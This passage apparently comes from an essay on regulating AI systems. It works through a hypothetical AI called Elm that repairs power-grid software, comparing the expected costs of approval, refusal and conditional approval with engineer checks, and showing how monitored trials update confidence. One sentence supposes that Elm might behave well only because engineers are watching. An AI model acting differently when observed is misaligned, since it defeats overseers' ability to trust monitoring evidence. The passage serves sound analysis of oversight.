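The regulator is now 93% confident that Elm won't cause a power cut. Suppose a power cut would cost £500 million, while refusing a harmless Elm would cost suppliers and their customers £20 million over six months. A wrongful approval would then cost 25 times as much as a wrongful refusal. Under the 1/(k + 1) rule, the chance of harm must be below 1 in 26, so the regulator needs more than 96.2% confidence to approve Elm. If approval and refusal were the only choices, it should refuse.

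It could also approve Elm on the condition that an engineer checks each repair before Elm installs it and that suppliers can restore the old software within minutes. Suppose these conditions would reduce the cost of a power cut to £60 million but cost £6 million in staff time if Elm is harmless.

| Decision | Cost if Elm would cause a power cut (7%) | Cost if it wouldn't (93%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
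| Approve | £500 million | £0 | £35.0 million |
| Refuse | £0 | £20 million | £18.6 million |
| Approve with conditions | £60 million | £6 million | £9.8 million |

Conditional approval has by far the lowest expected cost here, and it remains the best choice whenever the regulator's confidence is between about 81% and 98.7%. Below that range, even a limited power cut is too likely. Above it, the checks cost more than they save. Two regulators with 85% and 95% confidence therefore don't need to resolve their difference, because both should approve the system under the same conditions.

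Conditions also produce evidence. Suppose engineers who check repairs for six months have a 70% chance of noticing if Elm is dangerous and never raise a false alarm. If they notice nothing, the regulator's confidence that Elm is safe rises from 93% to 97.8%. That is high enough to approve Elm if the only alternative is refusal, but slightly too low to drop the conditions. A second clean period would raise it to 99.3%, which is enough to drop them, assuming the costs are the same. But if Elm behaves well only because engineers are watching, it would get through both periods for the same reason, and the second would add almost no evidence.

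To enforce the conditions, the regulator should decide before the trial starts which events would end approval, and someone independent of the supplier and the developer should have the power to end it. Otherwise, after a year of use, suppliers may depend on Elm so heavily that refusing it would cost far more than £20 million, and the regulator may lower its standard without new evidence of safety.

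For some systems, no condition can reduce the harm enough. If a wrongful approval could cost £100 billion and a wrongful refusal £20 million, a yes-or-no rule requires 99.98% confidence to approve, far more than the 95% links in Elm's case could support. Conditional approval helps only if the conditions would prevent most of that loss. Conditions can't do that for a model whose weights the developer publishes, because nobody could enforce them.
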